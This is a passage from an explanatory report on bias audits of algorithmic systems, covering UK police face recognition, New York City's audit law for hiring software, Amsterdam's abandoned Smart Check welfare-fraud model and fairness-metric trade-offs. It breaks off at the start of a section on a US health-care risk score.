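The data regulator audited South Wales Police and neighbouring Gwent Police in 2025 and found that their procedures gave "a high level of assurance" (ICO, 2025). Its auditors looked at training, record-keeping and data protection, but did not assess the technology in detail. A reader who saw only the verdict could easily have assumed that it covered more. The regulator's wider findings, published in August 2026, showed mixed compliance with data protection law across a sample of forces, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

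Essex Police did pause its use of live face recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist, after a test it had requested from researchers at the University of Cambridge. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth report that 188 actors walked past the cameras. The system recognised about half of those on the watchlist and was significantly more likely to recognise Black people than others. It wrongly identified only six people, but four of them were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample. After pausing deployments, the force worked with the supplier on the software and revised its procedures, and then said it was ready to resume.

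The higher rate of correct recognition is harder to judge than the false matches. The system makes no error when it recognises a Black offender, but it is more likely to miss a White one. If a force fixed this by recognising everyone equally well, it would catch more offenders, but it could also track everyone more reliably, which opponents of better face recognition fear.

Police use of face search has grown, and forces ran more than 250,000 searches in 2024. In 2025 the inspectorate that later criticised the checks told forces to "fully exploit" searches of stored pictures and to run one before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025).

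### The government's plan for a law

No single British law governs police face recognition, but the government promised one on 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectors reported. According to the Home Office, independent testers will have to check police technologies for bias by age, sex and race, and a new watchdog will set standards with the government and be able to seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) adds that the watchdog will take over the work of several existing oversight bodies.

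Compulsory testing would not have changed much in 2024, because an independent test had already found the bias in the national database's software. Police had no duty to tell the regulator, publish the threshold or justify lowering it to someone outside policing. The new law could impose those duties, but the government has not said that it will. Another promised rule would let police use face recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. That makes sense for live cameras but has little bearing on searches of stored photographs.

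William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but found it short of detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will decide whether a particular use of the technology is acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. When he published it on 17 November, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules, before Parliament.

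## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, while the British government is still preparing a law that would make police test their technology for bias. The city was the first jurisdiction in the world to order bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), so it offers the longest record of what happens when audits are compulsory.

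Employers use hiring software to rank résumés and score applicants' recorded interviews and test answers. Campaigners had objected to some of it for years. In 2019 the privacy group EPIC urged the Federal Trade Commission to act against HireVue's assessments (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025, *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*).

### What the law requires

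New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated tools that screen people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. The company that made the software has no duties under the law, though it may commission an audit for its customers to rely on.

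The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. But the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, and the city does not approve or license auditors. Birhane and colleagues would probably not call most of these audits external.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one would need an audit. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the public comments on the city's draft rules and found that vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil society groups had warned that employers would use this definition to declare themselves exempt.

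This law requires an employer to publish a bad audit result but does not require any other response to it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, according to the city's guidance.

### The impact ratio

The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most often selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. The auditor calculates the ratio for women and men, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Black women.

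American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

When a tool scores candidates without selecting any, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all candidates, then compares those shares. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues show in *Local Law 144* (2023) how this method can miss bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the men's scores are more spread out, the 20 highest scorers might be 18 men and two women. An employer that interviews only those 20 will select 18% of the men and 2% of the women, a ratio of 0.11.

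Filippi and colleagues, who worked for the audit firm Holistic AI, also found the problem in real data. A recruitment company used ten models to score about 77,000 candidates from 0 to 100 and selected those above 50. The team checked each model for bias by sex and by ethnicity, for a total of 20 comparisons. In three of them, the company's cut-off produced a ratio below 0.8 for some group, but the city's method did not.

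In a hypothetical example from the city's rules, an employer uses a tool to score applicants for "culture fit". Only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 would still allow the employer to keep using the tool once it had published that figure.

### How pooling employers can hide bias

Several employers that use the same tool may combine their data in one audit. The following example, also invented, shows what can go wrong.

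| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.63 |
| Employer 2 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 28 of 110 (25%) | 51 of 110 (46%) | 1.00 |

Each employer selects men at a much higher rate than women, but in the combined figures women have the higher selection rate and the men's ratio is 0.55. An auditor who saw only the last row might advise the employers to help men. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because most of the women applied to employer 1, which selects about half of its applicants, while most of the men applied to employer 2, which selects about a fifth.

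Pooling data can help an auditor find a fault in the software that would not be detectable in any single employer's records. Employer 1, for example, had only ten male applicants, so a different decision about one man would have changed the men's rate by ten percentage points. The auditor could keep the benefit of having more applicants and avoid the reversal by calculating each employer's ratio before combining the ratios.

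The city does not require that step. Its guidance lets employers pool their data even if they hire for different kinds of jobs, and an employer that has never used the tool may rely entirely on other employers' data. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that readers often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that had posted it. It also found that different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted audits of HireVue tools with identical results. Pooling might explain the matches, but there was no mention of it in the documents.

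### How many employers published an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The team then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers. It ended up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

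The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no report on its website might not use such software, might have decided that its software was exempt, or might have commissioned an audit and kept the result to itself. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Nobody outside the companies could check this, so Wright and colleagues could count the employers that had complied but not those that had failed to. They call this situation "null compliance". The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is a poor guide to hiring in shops or warehouses.

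The published results were good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall below that level. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer might have stopped using the tool.

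An employer with a bad audit result has a clear reason to hide it. The fine for using an unaudited tool every day for a year would be at most about $547,500, while a discrimination lawsuit that relied on the published figures could cost much more. The evidence fits selective publication well but does not prove it, because employers with fair tools may have been more willing to commission an audit.

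### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

That looks much worse than nine ratios out of 386 partly because the two studies counted different things. One audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were low, independently of one another, more than a third of audits with 20 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. The later study also covered many more audits.

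A single low ratio is weak evidence of bias if the group is small. Suppose a fair tool selects half of all applicants, and a group has only ten members. The tool has a 17% chance of selecting three or fewer of them, which would give the group a ratio of 0.6 or less against a group selected at a 50% rate. An auditor who calculates 20 ratios for groups this small should expect a few low ones even if the tool treats everyone alike.

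Missing information can also make a tool look less biased than it is. In 83% of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6.

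Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for every audit that gave the necessary numbers. If all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, 28% could have been. Both figures are worst cases, because they assume that the tool rejected every missing applicant in the group. A published ratio of 0.9 is therefore often compatible with a serious disadvantage, but these figures don't show that the disadvantage exists.

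The rules allow an auditor to use "test data" instead of real applicants' data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports did so. The city set no standards for test data. In some cases the auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function rather than the hiring tool, so those audits provide no information about the tool.

Companies and auditors nevertheless made strong claims, including in these documented cases of audit washing. One audit that relied entirely on test data showed every result in green, meaning "clear". One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently did not state how many applicants were in each group. Another auditor said that tools had passed its standards even though it did not know the race or sex of most applicants.

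### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most thought the law was well meant but ineffective. Getting data was one of the auditors' main difficulties. The employer had to obtain an audit, but the vendor often held the records and had no duty to share them. Some auditors said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had hindered their work.

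The auditors also had a lot of freedom in choosing which records to use. One said someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The city forbids auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said some still inferred it from names. One client that had no data on gender assumed that half of its applicants were women because half of Americans are. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent, which the city's rules do not allow.

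Clients were often reluctant to accept a bad result. One auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief, beginning with the claim that they must have sent the wrong data.

Many of these problems arise because the law lets auditors analyse a table of past applicants without running the software. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. With this access, an auditor can submit applications that differ in only one respect, such as the applicant's name, and attribute any difference in the scores to the tool. Past selection rates, however, may also reflect who applied and what recruiters decided.

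Testing one tool would not always be enough. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) point out in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that an employer may combine one vendor's program for reading résumés with another's for ranking them, then set its own cut-off. Each part might pass a test alone while the combination disadvantages some group. They reviewed research and laws and did not test such a system, but their argument shows how hard it can be to decide what "the tool" is.

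### What the law leaves out

The required audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a tutoring company that settled a federal lawsuit over software alleged to have rejected women over 55 and men over 60. If the software rejected older people of every race and both sexes at similar rates, its impact ratios could still have shown little disparity.

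Age would be easy to add to the audits, since an auditor could compare applicants over and under 40. Disability would be harder, because a single ratio for all disabled applicants could hide a problem that affects only some of them. A tool that scores speech, for example, might fail people who stammer but not people who use wheelchairs. Many applicants also have good reason not to disclose a disability to an employer. An auditor could instead ask disabled people to try the tool and see where it fails them. Employers must tell applicants how to request an accommodation, but Local Law 144 does not require them to offer another way to apply.

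Auditors may also omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for Eticas.ai, a company that sells audit software, argue in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that the city should drop the exemption because it excludes people the law is meant to protect. Dropping it would produce many unreliable ratios, since a group that small may contain only a handful of applicants. But a fixed percentage can also exclude groups that are large enough for a useful ratio, such as a group of nearly 2,000 people among 100,000 applicants.

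The audit does not test whether the tool works, which is its most important omission. Consumer Reports describes a journalist who answered an interview app's questions entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for her English. The impact ratio cannot detect a fault like that because it does not measure who is qualified. An employer that chose applicants at random would get ratios close to 1.0 if it had enough applicants, but it would turn away good candidates of every race and sex. Conversely, a job that requires fluent Spanish may produce unequal selection rates for a legitimate reason, and the ratio alone cannot distinguish that from discrimination.

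### Whether the audits harmed applicants

Nobody has shown that an applicant lost a job because of one of these audits. The misleading statements Gerchick and colleagues collected could have led employers to buy or keep biased tools, but their study did not track what employers did next.

The evidence that the law has failed to help most applicants is much better. The students were looking specifically for audits and seldom found one. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the published reports explained enough to help an applicant decide what to do. Even an applicant who understood the figures would not know whether human recruiters did better, since employers do not publish impact ratios for them.

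For the same reason, it is unclear how applicants fared when employers gave up the software. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some did so even though the city was not enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it still used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Applicants gained if the software was worse than the recruiters who replaced it, but may have lost if it was better. The résumé experiments with White- and Black-sounding names showed that human recruiters discriminate too.

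The law may also have put honest employers at a disadvantage. An employer that publishes a poor ratio gives potential plaintiffs evidence that it could have kept private by deciding its tool was exempt. This gives employers a reason to avoid the audit instead of improving the tool. The effect is plausible given the law's design, and the auditors' accounts of unpublished reports support it, but nobody has measured how often employers avoid audits for this reason.

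### Enforcement and later laws

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a critical review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Although these were not proven, the difference is too large to put down to a few borderline judgements.

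The department had relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). This may be partly because applicants could not get through. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's telephone hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place. Applicants could also see little to complain about, because an employer that fails to audit its hiring software may also fail to disclose using it. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, asking companies to demonstrate their tools.

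Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City*, published by the law firm WilmerHale on 17 November 2026, describes a department with more money, more staff and a new research division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Better enforcement would produce more audits and more accurate ones, but it would not change what auditors must measure or oblige employers to act on the results.

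The city's law depends on others to act on a bad result, and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was an obvious candidate. But in April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing civil rights laws against disparate impact, the kind of discrimination that an impact ratio measures. The order did not repeal those laws, so rejected applicants can still sue. Chien and colleagues list a case, pending in May 2025, in which applicants accuse the software company Workday of discriminating by race, age and disability. Such lawsuits are slow and expensive, and applicants cannot use an audit as evidence if they cannot find it.

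Defenders of the law can reasonably say that somebody had to go first. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better". Some auditors said the law had led clients to document their software and let more of their staff discuss how to use it. Most of the published reports would not exist without the law, and although many were poor, they allowed researchers to identify the weaknesses in the rules.

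This defence is convincing only if later laws correct the mistakes, and so far the results are mixed. Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. That rule covers the outcome, which New York's audit law leaves to others, but it does not require an audit that might reveal discrimination. Connecticut drew on New York's law for rules that take effect in October 2027, but requires notices instead of bias audits. Its courts may still consider an employer's own testing when they decide a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to test.

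New York City has kept its audit requirement. Under *Local Law 25 of 2026*, the city must also study how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees and must publish a report.

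## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud system

New York's law lets an employer keep using a hiring tool after a bad audit. Amsterdam's city government stopped its own project, Smart Check, in 2023 because it could not rule out bias. Officials had built the system to pick out welfare applications for the city to investigate.

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers this history as part of a joint investigation of Smart Check by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

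Data-protection law prevented the city from giving the journalists applicants' records. The journalists instead sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains. The journalists therefore had to trust the city's figures. Officials also could not exactly reproduce some of their earlier results, though the main findings stayed the same.

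### What Smart Check predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home, sometimes unannounced. These investigations may delay payments, and more than half find no wrongdoing.

The city wanted software to take over the first screening so it could investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

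The software learned from 3,400 past investigations. It calculated each applicant's risk score from 15 pieces of information, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers chose a type of model that lets staff see how it reaches a score. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal a person's ethnic group.

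The training data had two weaknesses. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The label also recorded a staff member's judgement, which the city admitted was open to interpretation. If staff had been quicker to find fault with migrants, the software could have learned to do the same. A test that relied on similarly biased judgements would then count some wrong flags as correct.

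### The first test and the correction

The city first tried the software on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model, shown here as percentages.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flags ÷ all applicants in the group | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Wrong flags ÷ all applicants in the group | 13.7 | 17.7 |
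| Wrong flags ÷ applicants who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9 | 43.9 |
| Wrong flags ÷ all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.6 | 33.3 |

The first three measures suggest that the software treated non-Dutch applicants worse, but the last suggests the opposite, because a flag was more often wrong when the applicant was Dutch.

Officials chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the software wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones. But among applicants who needed no investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. The city's measure shows a smaller gap because it divides the number of wrongly flagged applicants by everyone in the group, including those who did need investigation. The figures imply that applicants who needed investigation made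 up about 60% of the non-Dutch group and 47% of the Dutch group.

By the city's measure, the software also wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities nearly twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce software, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people.

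To correct the software, the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of whom needed investigation, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of whom did. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups appear to contain 50 people who needed investigation. The city adjusted the weights of people who did not need investigation in the opposite direction. The reweighted data give the software less basis for treating signs of a non-Western background as signs of a problem.

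In the city's tests, the retrained software wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the two groups. It was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. Paul de Koning, who managed the live trial that followed, told the journalists, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

The correction widened the gap in the false discovery rate. It also widened the gap between parents and other applicants, because the software became even more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents. The city had not checked for that. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women.

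### Why fairness measures conflict

Amsterdam could not have satisfied every measure in the table however hard it tried, as an invented example shows. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each. In group A, 100 people need investigation, and in group B, 200 do. In each group, the software flags 60% of the people who need investigation, and half of the people it flags do need it.

| | Group A | Group B |
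|---|---|---|
| People who need investigation | 100 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 60 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 60 | 120 |
| Innocent people (who need no investigation) | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |

The software finds the same share of cases in both groups, and a flag is equally likely to be correct in either group. But an innocent person in group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent person in group A.

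The general rule follows from counting the flags. If a share *p* of a group needs investigation, the software finds a share *r* of those people, and a share *v* of its flags is right, then:

False positive rate = *r* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v*

If *r* and *v* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the software never wrongly flags anyone or never finds a case.

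A developer could equalise the false positive rates by reducing group B's wrong flags from 120 to 53. But if the software still found the same 120 cases, 69% of its flags in group B would be right, compared with 50% in group A. Investigators who noticed this would have reason to be more suspicious of people from group B. Amsterdam's measure would instead require 60 wrong flags in each group. The false positive rates would then be 6.7% in group A and 7.5% in group B, and 67% of group B's flags would be right.

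An imperfect system cannot make all these measures equal when the groups differ in the share of people who need investigation. Someone therefore has to choose which inequality to accept, and the measurements do not determine that choice. Lighthouse Reports goes too far in writing that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another, because a more accurate system can narrow several gaps at once, and a perfect one would have no wrong flags in either group.

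### Reaching equality by treating people worse

The developer could also equalise the false positive rates in the example by keeping group B's rate the same and wrongly flagging 135 people in group A instead of 60. Both rates would be 15%, and 75 more innocent people would face suspicion without any benefit to group B.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down, which means treating a better-served group worse for the sake of equality without helping the other group. The company in the mulching satire levelled down when it corrected its system.

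Their main example is software that predicts lung cancer. Suppose that 100 White and 100 Black patients will develop the disease, and the software identifies 80 of the White patients but only 60 of the Black ones. The developers lower the threshold for labeling a Black patient high-risk, and the software now identifies 70. Lowering it further would send too many healthy people for scans. The developers could still close the gap by making the software miss ten more White patients, but those patients would lose the chance of early treatment and no Black patient would benefit.

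Few developers would do this deliberately. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that it happens when developers ask for equal results with the smallest possible loss of accuracy. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some of these. The software therefore changes uncertain predictions in both groups, which helps one group and harms the other. In tests of two popular fairness toolkits, they found that both narrowed gaps partly by lowering results for the group that had been doing better. One of these tests used reweighting, as Amsterdam did.

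If a city can afford only 500 investigations, sparing one person means investigating someone else. One group's loss then benefits someone, so it is not levelling down. Where a loss would benefit nobody, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum standard that the system must meet for every group. Amsterdam could have required the software to flag no more than 5% of innocent people in any group. The software would probably have missed more real problems, but the city would have had no reason to flag anyone just to make the groups' figures match.

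It is unclear whether Amsterdam levelled down. Reweighting made problem cases among people with Western nationalities count for more, which tends to raise the scores of similar applicants. If non-Western applicants received fewer wrong flags, the change moved a burden from one group to another rather than levelling down. To find out, an auditor would need to compare each group's rate of wrong flags on the same applications before and after reweighting.

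### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city used Smart Check to screen nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, a staff member first checked whether a flagged application really needed investigation. A second person then investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. A wrong flag therefore did not necessarily lead to an investigation or a refusal.

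Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The software was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the city intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

The software was trained on data in which more than half of the cases were problems, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applications, which would explain the excess of flags. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction.

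Chance may explain some of the gap between men and women. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the software wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Women would have been wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but a system that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. With more wrong flags, the same percentage gap would be stronger evidence of bias.

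The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The uncertainty about bias is understandable with so few applications, but the claim about performance is harder to reconcile with the journalists' findings. The journalists also disagree among themselves about whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. Lighthouse Reports states that the software fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, the city had no direct comparison between the two methods.

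De Koning and others on the team wanted to test for about another year. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city's executive responsible for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm "contained enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

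### Whether the city should score applicants at all

City officials presented the plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022, long before the pilot, the council replied that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

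The arithmetic partly supports this argument. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and software finds 60% of them with a false positive rate of 6.7%, it will flag 18 fraudulent applications and 65 that are not. But Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. Such mistakes are more common than fraud, so more of its flags could have been useful.

The city removed age and some other variables in response to the council's criticism, then continued the project. On its research site, the city presents this as evidence that citizen participation played "a crucial role". The recipients influenced the design, but the city followed their main advice only after its own test had failed.

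De Zwart told the journalists that the city had used every tool for responsible AI on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what citizens will do. That objection only partly applies to Smart Check, which assessed applications that people had already submitted. A related objection that fits better is that an applicant with complete and honest paperwork could still attract suspicion because other people with a similar history had made mistakes.

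Officials replied that caseworkers are biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that ending it was also a decision to return to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than they hold caseworkers.

This is a good reply to people who object only to the software's bias, but it does not answer recipients who object to being under suspicion at all. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with burdensome paperwork, officials' distrust of recipients, and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. De Zwart suggested building software to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied for it.

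Better safeguards might not have persuaded recipients to accept the system. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of what benefit recipients think about AI in welfare decisions. Offering them a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition. That opposition is relevant to whether a city should impose scoring on people who cannot apply elsewhere, though it does not prove that scoring is wrong.

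### The student-grant checks

From 2012 to 2023, the national agency that pays Dutch student grants used a simple formula, which nobody tested for bias, to choose whom to check for improper claims. The formula scored more than 350,000 students. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents.

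None of the three criteria mentions ethnicity, but together they singled out students with a non-European migration background more often than others. This went unnoticed for over ten years. In 2023 the non-profit Algorithm Audit examined the formula using grouped figures on students' origins from the national statistics office. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced a €61 million compensation plan. Indirect discrimination means that a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

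Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, later tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on origins. Their software grouped similar students into clusters and looked for clusters that the formula rated high-risk unusually often. The most affected cluster contained many vocational students who lived near their parents. The formula itself targeted such students, which makes the result less impressive. Only the statistics office's figures showed that they were also more likely to have a migration background. The method can help auditors decide where to look when they have no data on ethnicity, but people still have to find out who is in the cluster and whether the treatment is justified.

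The audit compared how often the formula rated each group high-risk, not how often it was wrong. The first version of Smart Check also did badly on this measure, flagging 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. After the correction, Amsterdam judged Smart Check only by its wrong flags.

### Was stopping a failure or a success?

If the purpose of auditing is to keep a faulty system from spreading, Amsterdam's tests succeeded. The student-grant formula affected hundreds of thousands of people before anyone acted, while Smart Check screened fewer than 1,600 applications in live use. The city also disclosed its software to journalists and published its doubts, even though this exposed it to criticism.

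The tests before the pilot look less successful. They led officials to believe that the software was fair, and de Koning's remark links that result directly to the decision to try it on real applicants. Before the pilot, the city stated in the Algorithm Register that the software treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost every sensitive characteristic. This is stronger evidence than the New York audits that a good result can help put a system into use. However, the journalists do not identify anyone whom the software harmed, and caseworkers might have flagged many of the same people, so this is not evidence of an injury.

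A longer test before launch might have found the problems, but it could not have ruled them out. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. If she is right, even a cautious city needs a live trial, which puts some applicants at risk. That makes it more important to decide first whether the system is worth having. City councillor Elisabeth IJmker said councillors learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after officials had worked on it for years.

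It is unknown whether applicants are better off without Smart Check. Caseworkers are again screening their applications, and according to the city's own analysis, caseworkers wrongly flag women and Dutch people more often than others. Groot Wassink wrote in a 2024 draft letter to the council (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*) that the city could not prevent bias because every human being has it. He pointed out that a second person checks each decision on benefits, and announced a trial in which staff would investigate some randomly chosen cases as well as those that looked suspicious.

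Random checks could show whether caseworkers are biased, which is what the city most needs to know. If investigators found problems equally often among randomly chosen women and men, but caseworkers flagged women more often, the difference would be hard to justify. The city also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

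## An audit that found and corrected a flaw in health-care risk scores

Amsterdam reweighted Smart Check's training data but did not change what the software predicted. In 2019, auditors of American health-care software traced a racial bias to what the software predicted. In a test, they and the software's manufacturer removed most of the bias by having it predict something else.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a score that helps hospitals choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The paper did not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sells through its Optum division.

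At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. For other patients in the top 45%, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict what the patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. The hospital then treated the predicted cost as a measure of how much help the patient needed.

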